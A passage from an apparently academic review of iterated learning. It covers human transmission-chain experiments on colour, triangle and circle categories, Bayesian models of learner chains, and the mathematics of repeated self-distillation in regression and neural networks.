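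Each participant saw six randomly chosen chips per term and then named all 330. Participants therefore saw 12 examples in a chain with two terms and 36 in a chain with six, or at most 11% of the chips. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so memory played little part, and the bottleneck came almost entirely from not seeing the terms for the other chips.

To compare a participant's system $C$ with that of a survey speaker, $C'$, the researchers used *variation of information*:

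$$VI(C, C') = H(C) + H(C') - 2\,I(C;C').$$

Here $H$ is a system's entropy, the uncertainty about which term a randomly chosen chip has, and $I$ is the information the two systems share. Identical groupings are 0 bits apart. In the earlier example with four greys, the two-word system that joins neighbours is 1 bit away from the four-word system and 2 bits away from the system that joins opposite ends.

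In the 20 chains with random starts, the distance between the invented systems and the survey's languages fell significantly. From the fourth generation on, the systems were about as close to those languages as the languages are to each other, with no statistically significant difference. This is a sensible standard because the languages vary too much for any system to match them all. But it is an average, so a system could meet it without closely resembling any one language.

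A random scatter of colour terms is so unlike a human language that almost any tidying would bring it closer. Xu and colleagues therefore shifted every category in the final systems along the hue dimension, which kept the categories just as tidy but moved them to different colours. The shifted systems matched the survey significantly worse. People in the chains had grouped similar colours together and had also put the boundaries roughly where languages tend to put them.

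All the participants spoke English, so they might have been reconstructing English categories. To test this, the researchers asked nine other people to sort the same chips using *black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*. Their systems were much more similar to one another than to the chains' final systems. This is weaker evidence against an English influence than it seems, because most of the chains had fewer than six terms, and a system with two terms cannot closely match one with six even if its boundary follows an English one. The chains' systems also moved closer to English over the generations. Xu and colleagues accept that they cannot separate biases common to all people from the effects of knowing English. Doing so would require speakers of many languages, including languages of non-industrial societies, which they estimate would be as big an undertaking as the World Color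 Survey.

### Triangles with no ready-made categories

The colour experiment also limited the number of categories in advance. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, removed that limit and chose items with few everyday names. A computer drew triangles by picking three points at random and marking one corner with a dot. There are about six quadrillion possible triangles. Participants could type any word they liked and never had to name a triangle they had seen in training, so they could not succeed by memorising.

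In the first experiment, each person in four chains of ten learned words for 48 triangles and then named 96 new ones. Half of the new triangles, with their names, became the next person's training set. The other half were the same for everyone, so the researchers could compare generations. At the start, each of these 48 shared triangles had a different word. By the tenth generation, three chains used six or seven words for them, and the fourth used a single word, *mika*, for them all.

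Each surviving word covered a group of similar triangles. In one chain, *fama* meant medium-sized thin triangles, *muaki* smaller open ones and *fod* larger open ones, while extremely thin triangles had names beginning with *kazi*. The boundaries differed between chains, but people generally named shape and size and ignored where a triangle was or which way it pointed. Other people, who learned no words, also relied on shape and size when they rated how different the triangles looked, so the categories seem to follow what people notice about triangles.

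In the second experiment, participants could use each word for no more than three of the triangles that would go to the next person, so at least 16 words were passed on. The filter in the 2008 alien-language experiment had led to words built from meaningful parts, but no such parts appeared here, and even the categories were weak. People kept making a handful of distinctions but used several similar words for each, and this variation made the languages hard to learn.

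Carr and colleagues suggest that the filter worked in 2008 because the pictures already differed along clear dimensions, which people could reflect in the words. The 2008 filter also left each word with only one picture, and participants did not know about it. People naming triangles, by contrast, could use a word for up to three triangles, and the computer told them when they had used one too often.

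In the third experiment, pairs of people learned the language and then used it with each other. One described a triangle, and the other tried to pick it out from six. Even the best pair got only 46 of 96 right, when guessing would get about 16. Still, later generations were significantly more accurate than earlier ones, and clear structure appeared early in the chains.

| | Learning only | Limit on reusing words | Pairs who communicate |
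|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | Fell from 48 to between 1 and 7 | Stayed high | Usually higher than with learning only |
| Average transmission error, generations 1 to 10 | Fell significantly | 80% to 66% | 80% to 50% |
| Similar triangles get similar or identical words | In three of four chains | Weakly, in two of four chains | Strongly, from early on |
| Structure inside words | No | No | In two of four chains |

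One of the languages combined the parts *ba*, *da*, *fa*, *ma* and *piku*. A single *piku* usually meant that a triangle was small or fairly thin. A word with *piku* at both ends meant that the triangle was very thin, and the three thinnest triangles were called *pikupiku*. The rules had many exceptions, and some parts had no clear meaning, like the *cran* in "cranberry".

Both the limit on reusing words and the need to communicate kept more words in use, but only communication gave people a reason to choose words that another person could interpret. So forcing a language to have many labels does not ensure that they mark useful distinctions. Each experiment had four chains, which makes it harder to say how reliably communication produces structure inside words.

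### Do learners prefer simple categories or informative ones?

Carstensen, Xu, Smith and Regier argued in 2015 that learning can keep categories informative as well as make them simple. They reanalysed the colour chains of Xu and colleagues and found that the systems had become more informative and more like human languages, even though nobody had used them to communicate. They found the same in new chains with words for spatial relations. A 2012 study of grammar by Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport also found that learners made artificial languages more efficient for communication.

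Carstensen and colleagues measured informativeness by *communicative cost*, which is lower for more informative systems:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{m} p(m)\,\bigl[-\log_2 p(m \mid C_m)\bigr].$$

Here $p(m)$ is how often a speaker needs to refer to item $m$, $C_m$ is the category that contains it, and $p(m \mid C_m)$ is the probability that a listener who hears the category's name will guess $m$. The listener is more likely to guess typical members than unusual ones. Cost therefore falls when there are more categories or when the members of each category are more alike.

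In the circles experiment of 2020, Carr and colleagues tested whether people prefer informative systems or simple ones. They first simulated chains of learners who use Bayes' rule to infer how up to four names divide the 64 circles. Some learners had a prior of $2^{-\text{description length}}$, which favours simple systems, and others had a prior of $2^{-\text{cost}}$, which favours informative ones. Because the second prior distinguished only weakly between compact and scattered categories, the researchers also tried a much stronger version, raised to the power of 500.

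The simulations made different predictions, which the researchers compared with the 12 human chains.

| Learners | Number of categories | Typical shape on the grid | Communicative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, prefer simple systems | Falls | Stripes | Falls, then rises |
| Simulated, prefer informative systems | Stays at four | Scattered | No change |
| Simulated, strongly prefer informative systems | Stays at four | Four square blocks | Falls steadily |
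| People | Fell in 11 of 12 chains | Stripes | No significant change over ten generations |

The human chains ran until two people in a row gave exactly the same answers. Two chains ended with one category, one with two, eight with three, and one with all four. The ten chains with more than one category all divided the circles into stripes, eight by the angle of the line and two by the size of the circle. Overall, the names stayed about as informative as before, because tidier categories made them more informative while having fewer names made them less so.

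Carr and colleagues also calculated how well each prior predicted individual participants' answers from the examples they saw, and found the answers $2^{5960}$ times as probable under the preference for simplicity as under the other prior. The calculation excluded the quarter of participants whose answers bore little relation to their training. The ratio is so large partly because there were thousands of answers, and it compares only these two priors, so a preference for simplicity could still be an incomplete description of how people learn. For instance, the simulated learners made random errors at a constant rate, while people made fewer errors as the languages became easier.

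### Why compact categories fit both accounts

Suppose a chain of learners starts with colour terms scattered at random and ends with each term covering one connected patch of similar colours. We would expect this result whether learners prefer simplicity or informativeness, so it doesn't favour either account. A patch is easy to learn because remembering one typical colour may be enough. A small patch is also informative, because a listener who guesses a typical colour in it will not be far wrong.

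The accounts differ on how many categories should survive. Learners who prefer simplicity should lose some, while learners who prefer informativeness should keep as many as they can. According to Carr and colleagues, this difference had little chance to appear in either of the 2015 analyses. They say the colour experiment required each chain to use a set number of terms, so the systems could become simpler only by becoming tidier. (Xu and colleagues describe the number as a maximum, which would have let some terms disappear.) In the spatial relations experiment, people saw names for all the items, so categories would have disappeared slowly if at all.

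Carr and colleagues supported this explanation with another simulation, in which learners preferred only simplicity and saw every item twice, as in the spatial experiment. Over ten generations, communicative cost fell from 5 bits to about 4.7, much like the drop from about 5.8 to 5.5 in the human data. Over 100 generations, categories gradually disappeared and the cost rose again. A short chain can therefore make learners appear to prefer informative categories even if they have no such preference.

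Using circles made the two preferences easier to tell apart, because people can easily attend to the size of a circle and ignore the angle of its line, but find it hard to attend to the hue of a colour without its lightness. On the grid of circles, dividing by angle alone gives stripes, and dividing by both angle and size gives square blocks. If four categories have 16 circles each, two circles in the same square block differ by at most three steps in size and three in angle. Two circles in the same stripe can differ by seven steps in size, so stripes are less informative than square blocks. People chose stripes despite this.

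Both sides could be partly right, since communication can also make categories compact. If a guess that is close to correct is better than a random one, people who want to be understood have a reason to group similar things. Carr and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Silvey, Kirby and Smith that compared people sorting items alone, communicating, learning in chains, and doing both. Communication alone was not the best way to produce categories useful for communication. Chains of learners produced compact categories that happened to be useful. This suggests that informativeness can be a by-product of learning, though it doesn't rule out a weak preference for informative categories.

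### Approaching the efficiency limit without communicating

Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) reopened the question with the same colour and circle data in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*. They scored the systems with the Information Bottleneck (IB) and followed each chain from its random start. In both domains, the systems moved toward the IB limit, though not steadily, and became more similar to the optimal systems. Imel and Zaslavsky, who later gave language models the same colour task, report that all 20 human colour chains with random starts ended with highly efficient systems.

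This is consistent with the finding that communicative cost stayed flat in the circle chains, because IB efficiency is relative to a system's complexity. When a scattered category becomes compact, the system becomes more accurate and moves closer to the limit. When two neighbouring categories merge, the system becomes less accurate but also less complex, so it can stay just as close to the limit, even when only one name is left. Learners who cared only about simplicity could therefore also produce increasingly efficient systems.

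Imel and colleagues compared each final system with 1,000 shuffled versions of itself to check that it was efficient for more than trivial reasons. In all but two chains in each domain, the real system was more efficient than every shuffled version. For the circles, the exceptions must be the two chains that ended with one category, because shuffling a single category changes nothing. These results are good evidence that the categories fit the way people perceive the items. But shuffling breaks up compact categories, so almost any sensible grouping would pass the test, whatever preference had produced it.

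Most chains did not end with one name for everything, which is a better argument that people prefer something beyond simplicity. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have a flexible bias toward informativeness, which is weaker when they have no need to communicate. They also acknowledge that the result could be an artefact of the experiments. In the circle experiment, the researchers ended a chain as soon as two people agreed, so any later loss of categories went unrecorded. In one of the simulated chains with a preference for simplicity, three categories were still in use after 50 generations. When a system is already easy to learn, the examples can be enough to preserve it despite a mild preference for something simpler.

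The evidence so far suggests that learners mainly prefer simplicity. Preserving distinctions seems to depend less on learning than on communication, or on an experimental design that keeps names from disappearing. Carlsson and colleagues nevertheless describe the debate over how and why chains of learners produce efficient systems as unresolved. A more decisive experiment would let people drop categories freely, run for many generations after the system seems stable, and vary whether participants have to use the names to communicate.

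### Adults with categories of their own

Categories the adults already knew could have influenced all of these chains, and the colour chains most of all. The circles and triangles have no familiar set of names, but adults have already learned to notice size, shape and angle, and many languages have words for these features. Chains of young children, or of people with very different languages, would help to show how much such habits matter.

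The items are also unusually simple. Researchers can place colours or circles in a space with two or three dimensions and measure how similar any two are, but the measurements still involve choices. For the circles, Imel and colleagues assumed a weight of 0.7 for differences in angle and 0.3 for differences in size. They chose these weights by looking at which values made the chains most efficient, then kept them fixed across all chains and generations. Fixed weights cannot by themselves create a trend over time, but independent similarity ratings would be a safer basis for judging how close the systems came to the limit.

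Categories such as "aunt" or "cousin" depend on relationships rather than appearance. *Simple kinship systems are more learnable* (Smith, Frank and colleagues, 2020) reports three artificial-language experiments in which people learned simpler systems of words for relatives more easily. The preference for simplicity therefore extends beyond visual categories to at least one other domain.

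## What probability theory predicts for chains of learners

These chains of people drifted toward straight lines, stripes and compact groups of colours, which people seem to find easy to learn. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out whether every chain of idealised learners who follow Bayes' rule must end up reflecting the learners' preferences and, if so, how closely.

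### From one learner to a chain

Suppose there are only two ways to name the circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line. Under hypothesis A, a circle's name depends on the angle, and under hypothesis B, it depends on the size. Every learner has a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner sees a single circle with the name the previous learner gave it, and A and B always imply different names for that circle. 90% of the time, a learner gives the name that fits the hypothesis they believe, and 10% of the time they mistakenly give the name that fits the other hypothesis.

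To apply Bayes' rule, a learner multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of the name under that hypothesis, then divides each product by their sum. If the name fits A, the products are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for A and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for B, so A's probability is 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%. If the name fits B, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so A's probability is 0.08/0.26, or 30.8%. These new probabilities are the learner's *posterior*.

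The learner then chooses a hypothesis to use when naming a circle for the next person. A *sampler* chooses each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so after a name that fits B it still chooses A 30.8% of the time. A *maximiser* always chooses the more probable hypothesis, which here is B.

In a chain of samplers, a learner whose teacher believes B has a 10% chance of seeing a name that fits A and a 90% chance of seeing one that fits B. This learner therefore chooses A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or 37.4%. By the same calculation, a learner whose teacher believes A switches to B 9.4% of the time.

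A switch from B to A (37.4%) is about four times as likely as a switch from A to B (9.4%), so the share of learners who believe A grows until it is four times the share who believe B. The switches then cancel out, because 20% × 37.4% and 80% × 9.4% are both about 7.5%. At that point the chain is at 80% A and 20% B, which is the learners' prior.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens with any number of hypotheses and any kind of data. Let $T(i \mid j)$ be the probability that a learner chooses hypothesis $i$ when the teacher believes $j$. It is a sum over all the data $d$ that the teacher might produce:

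$$T(i \mid j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j).$$

What a learner chooses depends on the teacher's hypothesis but not on anything earlier in the chain, which makes the sequence of hypotheses a *Markov chain*. Now suppose that the teacher believes each hypothesis $j$ with its prior probability, $P(j)$. The probability that the learner chooses $i$ is then

$$\sum_j T(i \mid j)P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\sum_j P(d \mid j)P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i)P(i) = P(i).$$

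The first step reorders the sums. The second replaces the inner sum with $P(d)$, the overall probability of the data. The third applies Bayes' rule, and the last holds because the probabilities of all possible data under $i$ add up to 1. So if one generation matches the prior, the next one does too.

The chain will also reach the prior from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and the chain doesn't cycle at fixed intervals. If speakers in the example never slipped, learners could identify the speaker's hypothesis from any name, and the first learner's hypothesis would last forever. When the conditions hold, the starting point stops mattering because the starting data affect the chain only once, while the prior affects it at every generation.

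A single chain of samplers keeps switching between A and B, and in the long run it spends 80% of its generations on A, which matches the prior. If many chains run side by side, about 80% of them will be on A at any late generation. Statisticians use the same procedure, called *Gibbs sampling*, to sample from probability distributions that are too complicated to handle directly.

### Samplers, maximisers and speed

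Maximisers, by contrast, adopt whichever hypothesis fits the name they see when names are 90% reliable. They therefore switch in either direction 10% of the time and end up split evenly between A and B, despite their prior of 0.8 for A. If names are only 70% reliable, A still has a probability of 63% after a name that fits B. Maximisers then choose A whatever they see, and B disappears in one generation.

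The table shows the chance that a learner believes A in a chain whose first teacher believes B.

| Generation | Samplers, 90% reliable | Samplers, 70% reliable | Maximisers, 90% reliable | Maximisers, 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 71% | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 57% | 79% | 18% | 100% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 34% | 100% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 45% | 100% |
| Long run | 80% | 80% | 50% | 100% |

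The distance from the long-run value shrinks by a constant factor each generation. With two hypotheses, that factor is 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. For samplers, it is 0.53 with the more reliable names and 0.11 with the less reliable ones. Better information makes learners copy their teachers more faithfully, so a chain of samplers approaches its long-run value more slowly, but the value itself doesn't change.

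For samplers, the transmission bottleneck (the limit on how many examples each learner sees) also affects only how fast languages change. Griffiths and Kalish simulated samplers who could choose between 4 compositional languages and 256 holistic ones. When learners saw more examples, a language lasted for more generations, but over time each language was still as common as its prior implied.

For maximisers, the bottleneck also affects the outcome. In the same simulation, where the prior gave compositional languages half the probability, maximisers who saw one or two examples never chose a holistic language. Holistic languages appeared with three examples and were more common with ten, though they never lasted long. If maximisers in the circle example see two names instead of one, each 70% reliable, B survives and A ends up at 85%.

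### How a weak bias can produce a strong universal

The result for samplers was hard to reconcile with linguists' simulations, in which regular languages had emerged from many kinds of learners and the size of the bottleneck had been crucial. If people are samplers, the size of the bottleneck cannot matter in the long run, and a feature found in nearly every language implies an equally strong bias in learners.

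*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a 2006 conference paper that Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths developed further in 2007, showed that maximisers resolve the puzzle. To see why, suppose that half the circles in the earlier example have the same name under both hypotheses, so seeing one tells the learner nothing. The names of the other half are 90% reliable, as before. A maximiser who learns nothing chooses A, even if the prior for A is only 0.51. When the teacher believes B, the learner switches to A if the circle is uninformative (50%) or the name is misleading (5%). When the teacher believes A, the learner switches to B only if the name is misleading (5%). The odds in favour of A are therefore 55 to 5, so in the long run about 92% of learners choose A.

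A prior of 0.6 or 0.85 would give the same 92%. As long as the prior for A is between 0.5 and 0.9, how strongly learners favour A makes no difference. Samplers with a prior of 0.51 would end up at 51%.

Dowman and colleagues studied languages with four meanings, each of which follows one of four patterns, much as verbs can follow different patterns in the past tense. A language is fully regular if all four meanings follow the same pattern. Their learners slightly preferred regularity. If a sampler knew that three meanings followed one pattern and had no evidence about the fourth meaning, it would choose that pattern 30% of the time and each of the others 23% of the time, while a maximiser would choose that pattern every time.

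The researchers calculated how common each language becomes among maximisers when 5% of the examples contain errors. Adding up their results for languages of the same type gives the following shares.

| Type of language | Number of languages | Share of the prior | Long-run share, 10 examples | 6 examples | 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four meanings follow one pattern | 4 | 2% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
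| Three meanings follow one pattern | 48 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Less regular | 204 | 76% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

Fully regular languages start with only 2% of the prior, mainly because there are so few of them, but they come to dominate. The effect grows as the bottleneck tightens, because learners who see fewer examples have more gaps to fill. A learner who sees ten random examples has about a 6% chance of missing any given meaning, while one who sees three examples always misses at least one meaning.

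When the researchers made some meanings more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to stay irregular, because learners nearly always saw examples of them. The ten most common English verbs are likewise all irregular in the past tense. But no type of language gained an advantage when the learners had no preference between languages, so some bias is still necessary.

If weak biases are enough, strong ones bring little advantage in biological evolution. Kirby describes a model in which both genes and languages evolve. Whether the population began with a strong innate constraint or none, it ended with a very weak bias toward one type of language, and almost everyone spoke that type.

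It is not clear whether people are closer to samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish point to experiments in which people's choices match the probabilities of the options, which favours sampling. In *An experiment in iterated function learning*, Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the experiment with the coloured bars and found that some participants hedged between two relations. They suggest that people fall between the two types. The distinction affects how to interpret the ten circle chains that ended in stripes, of which eight divided the circles by angle and two by size. If people are samplers and the chains ran long enough, that split is a rough estimate of their prior. If they are maximisers, the split suggests that they favour angle but does not show by how much.

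### Learners who differ or misjudge each other

The proof also assumes that everyone has the same prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues showed in *When extremists win* (2018) that if people's priors differ, a chain doesn't end at the average of those priors.

Their simulated learners saw ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and then produced ten of their own. One group had a prior weakly biased toward the rule, equivalent to having already seen three sentences, two of which followed it. The other group had a prior strongly biased against the rule, equivalent to having already seen eleven sentences, one of which followed it. In separate chains of samplers, the rule appeared in 67% of sentences in the first group and 9% in the second, matching the proportions in their priors.

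In a chain with equal numbers of both kinds of learner, the average prior is 38%, but the rule appeared in only 27% of sentences because learners with the weak bias respond more to evidence. If $k$ of the ten sentences follow the rule, learners with the weak bias produce it at an average rate of $(2+k)/13$ and those with the strong bias at $(1+k)/21$. The prior has a weight of 3/13 in the first group's rate and 11/21 in the second's. In the mixed chain, learners with the weak bias used the rule 36% of the time, far below their prior of 67%, while the others used it 17.5% of the time, much closer to their prior of 9%.

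A small minority can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% strongly favoured the rule. The average prior was about 52%, but almost 80% of the sentences followed the rule. When the learners were maximisers, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth generation. Such a chain doesn't end at any group's prior or at the average, so an experimenter who inferred a bias from the result would attribute it to people who don't have it.

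Even when learners share the same prior, a chain of them can fail to converge to it if they misjudge how their data were produced. Navarro and colleagues imagine jurors who vote in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. All of them have heard the same evidence and believe with 60% probability that the plaintiff should win. Each juror also treats the previous vote as independent evidence with 90% reliability, although it is based on the evidence they have all heard. Because the jurors count that evidence twice, about 67% vote for the plaintiff in the long run, rather than 60%.

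### When the world affects the chain

In Griffiths and Kalish's model, the language a learner expects does not depend on the objects people talk about. Perfors and Navarro (2014) dropped this assumption in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*. If most of the objects around a learner are very small or very large, the learner might expect words for small and large before hearing anyone speak.

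Let $x$ be the objects a learner sees and $Q(x)$ the probability of encountering them. In an earlier version of the work, Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that a chain of samplers ends at approximately

$$\pi(h) = \sum_x P(h \mid x)\,Q(x),$$

provided that each learner sees a representative selection of objects. This is the average of what learners would believe after seeing the objects but before hearing any words. In the circle example, suppose the circles came in two clearly separate sizes, and learners considered such a collection 12 times as likely if names depend on size. The prior odds of 4 to 1 for A would become 3 to 1 for B, and the chain would settle at 25% A instead of 80%.

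To test this, the researchers ran chains of 20 people who learned words for 36 squares that varied in size and shade. In some chains, the squares had a large gap between the three smallest sizes and the three largest. In others, they had a similar gap between dark and light shades. The researchers scored how closely the words matched a division by size and a division by shade, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The final languages scored about 0.7 for the division with the gap and less than 0.1 for the other. When the squares were evenly spaced in size and shade, neither division scored above 0.1.

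There were only two chains in each condition, and the result doesn't require a new theory. Everyone in a chain named the same 36 squares, so learners who all preferred to give similar things the same name would still produce different languages for different sets of squares. Either way, the prior that matters is the one learners have after seeing the objects, and the chain departs from the one they had before.

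Objects can suggest a grouping, but they don't show which name is correct. Suppose instead that learners get fresh evidence about which hypothesis is true. In the circle example, let B be true, and let each learner see one name from the previous learner and one from an outside source that is right 90% of the time. Samplers who treat both names as evidence for the same hypothesis end up believing B 57% of the time, compared with 20% in a closed chain. Samplers who used only the outside source would believe B 63% of the time. Adding the name from the previous learner lowers accuracy because learners trust it as much as the one from the outside source, even though the previous learner is often wrong.

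The chain in this example no longer ends at the prior, but it doesn't reach the truth either. Evidence never accumulates because each learner passes on only a name, not the reasons for it. If learners passed on their whole posterior instead, then after ten generations with nine correct outside names and one wrong one, the odds for B would be more than ten million to one.

Other people's success can also provide feedback. Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, model a large population in which people who communicate well have more influence on the next generation. If everyone communicates equally well, the model reduces to iterated learning and the population ends at the prior. But in the original circle example, if samplers were twice as likely to learn from each believer in B as from each believer in A, the share who believe B would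 rise from 20% to 39%.

### Passing on beliefs with limited information

Real learners can pass on more than a single name but less than their whole posterior. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, from November 2025, examines the cases in between. Its simulated learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each generation observes one new outcome, updates its belief, and sends that belief to the next generation through a channel that carries a limited number of bits.

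After 20 generations, the results depended sharply on this limit.

- Below about 7 bits, later learners did worse than the first generation. When no information got through, each learner started with a fairly confident belief that the three outcomes were equally likely, which is harder to correct than having no opinion. A channel with two or three bits was even worse than one with none.
- Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, learners typically got worse for a few generations, then improved, and then stopped improving. Some beliefs almost never passed through such a channel intact, so learners could not build on them.
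- Above 10 bits, the learners did almost as well as if nothing had been lost.

These thresholds apply only to this task, but the general pattern held when the researchers changed the details. A chain with fresh evidence and a good channel approaches the truth and moves away from its original prior. With a poor channel, it ends up near beliefs the channel is biased toward, which may match neither the truth nor the learners' own prior.

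The researchers also proved a limit on how well any such chain can do. If the truth is one of $N$ equally likely possibilities, the probability that the last learner guesses wrong is at least

$$1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}.$$

Here $I$ is the smaller of two totals, both measured in bits: the information that learners pass on over the whole chain, and the information about the truth in their starting beliefs and observations. With 1,024 possibilities and $I = 4$, the last learner will be wrong at least half the time. Better communication can't help a chain whose learners have stopped observing anything new, nor can new observations that never reach the next generation.

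### Human labels at the start of a closed chain

In a closed chain, each learner gets all its evidence from the previous one. The truth enters the proof for such chains only to the extent that the learners' prior already reflects it. If a chain ends on A, we learn something about its learners, whether or not A is a sensible way to group the circles.

The same is true if the first teacher is human. Suppose people group the circles by angle and an AI model learns from them, but the model's prior is 0.2 for angle and 0.8 for size. With one name per generation at 90% reliability, a chain of samplers that starts with the human grouping still has it 63% of the time after one generation, 23% after five and 20% in the long run. With a prior of 0.8 for angle, the chain would have the human grouping 80% of the time in the long run, even if the first teacher had grouped the circles by size.

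In the long run, a closed chain therefore produces human concepts only if its learners have a bias similar to that of humans. In the short run, learners without such a bias can still preserve human concepts if each sees enough data to copy its teacher closely. A few generations of close copying may therefore be poor evidence of which concepts the chain will eventually produce.

A prior can come from earlier experience, so a language model trained on a lot of human writing could have acquired a human-like prior. Prompt chains can help test whether it has.

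Chains of AI models fit some of the assumptions better than chains of people do. Copies of one model start with the same prior, so no minority with a stronger bias can pull the chain toward it, though this could happen in a chain that mixes different models. But a neural network's prior is not written down as a list of probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, can be interpreted as a form of maximising, and for maximisers the outcome depends on the data as well as the bias.

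## The mathematics of networks trained on other networks' outputs

Because a neural network's prior is implicit, it is hard to predict where a chain of networks will end up. For some simple learners, though, researchers have worked out exactly what each generation keeps. The teacher's outputs break down into patterns of different strengths, and the weaker patterns generally disappear first.

### Shrinking every pattern, round after round

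Mobahi and colleagues studied a learner that fits a function to examples with numerical labels. Among the functions whose average error on those labels is within a fixed limit, the learner picks the one with the lowest penalty. In one of their examples the penalty is on curvature, so the learner picks the smoothest curve that passes near enough to the points. Building a preference like this into training is called *regularisation*. Without it, a learner may *overfit*, meaning that it reproduces the errors in its labels and predicts new cases badly. Too much regularisation makes the learner *underfit* and miss real features of the data.

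Any set of labels is a sum of simpler patterns. With the curvature penalty, these patterns are roughly waves, some rising and falling slowly across the range of inputs and others quickly. Each has a strength $d$, which is high when the penalty on that pattern is low. A wave that oscillates twice as fast has only about a sixteenth of the strength. Fitting the function multiplies each pattern in the labels by

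$$\frac{d}{c+d},$$

where $c$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A pattern much stronger than $c$ passes through almost unchanged, and one much weaker than $c$ almost vanishes.

In self-distillation, the predictions for the training examples become the labels for the next fit, which multiplies each pattern by this factor again. The table shows how much of each of three patterns would remain if $c$ stayed at 0.1.

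| Strength $d$ | After 1 fit | 2 fits | 5 fits | 10 fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 62% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.8% | 0.0006% | Almost nothing |

This can improve predictions at first. If the truth is a slow wave and the errors in the labels are mostly fast wiggles, the first few rounds remove far more error than truth. Later rounds have little error left to remove, but they keep shrinking the slow wave.

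A single fit with a heavier penalty would not have the same effect. The strongest pattern in the table is 100 times as strong as the weakest, so one fit can never preserve it more than 100 times as well, however large $c$ is. Five fits with $c$ at 0.1 preserve it 100,000 times as well as the weakest. Mobahi and colleagues use this difference to distinguish self-distillation from stopping training early, by which they mean accepting a larger error in a single fit.

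In their theorem, $c$ rises with each round because the allowed error stays the same while the labels shrink, so the allowed error becomes a larger share of the labels. Suppose there is only one pattern, of size 1, and the allowed error is 0.2. The function with the lowest penalty then has size 0.8, the next has size 0.6, and the fifth is zero everywhere. Once the labels are no larger than the allowed error, predicting zero for everything is close enough, and every later round gives zero again. In the researchers' example, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the solution collapsed after four fits.

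The theorem covers functions with this kind of penalty, not neural networks in general. Very wide networks behave approximately like such functions, so Mobahi and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They ran long chains of self-distillation on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Accuracy on new photographs rose over the first rounds and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. They also trained networks from scratch, stopping when the training error matched that of the self-distilled networks. The two sets of networks differed in accuracy on new photographs, which supports the claim that self-distillation and early stopping are different kinds of regularisation.

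### Keeping the original labels in view

The collapse to zero depends on students never seeing the original labels again. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, let each student learn from a weighted average of the original labels and the previous model's predictions. If the original labels have a weight of $\alpha$ in every round, then after infinitely many rounds the factor for each pattern settles at

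$$\frac{d}{c/\alpha + d}.$$

This equals the result of a single fit to the original labels with a penalty $1/\alpha$ times as heavy. If $c$ is 0.1 and the original labels have a weight of one quarter, 71% of the strongest pattern in the table survives indefinitely, along with 20% of the middle one and 2% of the weakest. The original labels prevent collapse, but weak patterns still end up weaker than they would after one ordinary fit.

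Developers can also choose a different weight for each round. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) showed that, for linear regression, additional rounds never increase the error if these weights are optimal, because a longer chain can always reproduce the result of a shorter one. In the most favourable cases, repeated self-distillation reduces the error by a factor as large as the number of input features. On real regression datasets, it reduced the error by up to 47%.

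Those favourable cases require the true relationship to lie entirely along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Repeated self-distillation can then suppress all the other directions, because they contain only noise. If part of the relationship lies in another direction, such a large gain is no longer guaranteed.

Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, considered all methods that rescale each direction in the inputs according to its strength. If some directions are unusually strong, using as many rounds of self-distillation as there are such directions gives the best predictions of any of these methods, and fewer rounds are always worse. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, ordinary penalised regression is already optimal, so self-distillation doesn't improve on it.

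Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, proved that a student trained on the right mixture of labels and the teacher's predictions improves on the teacher at almost any level of regularisation. When the teacher's penalty is too heavy, the best weight on its predictions is negative, because the teacher has shrunk everything too much and the student does better by moving away from it. For example, if an original label is 10, the teacher predicts 8 and the weight is −0.5, the student trains on a target of 11.

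Choosing these weights requires some real labels. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) examines a student that has only the teacher's predictions for new inputs. Such a student sometimes outperforms its teacher and sometimes does much worse. A suitable combination of the two models' predictions almost always beats the teacher. The teacher's outputs alone are not enough to find that combination, but a small set of correctly labelled examples is.

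### When examples are missing

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, found nearly the same formula for a chain of linear models, each trained on new inputs that the previous model labelled. Each model has fewer training examples than input features, so it cannot learn its teacher's whole function and leaves out whatever the examples don't determine.

On average, each fit multiplies the true signal along a direction by

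$$\frac{s}{s+\tau}.$$

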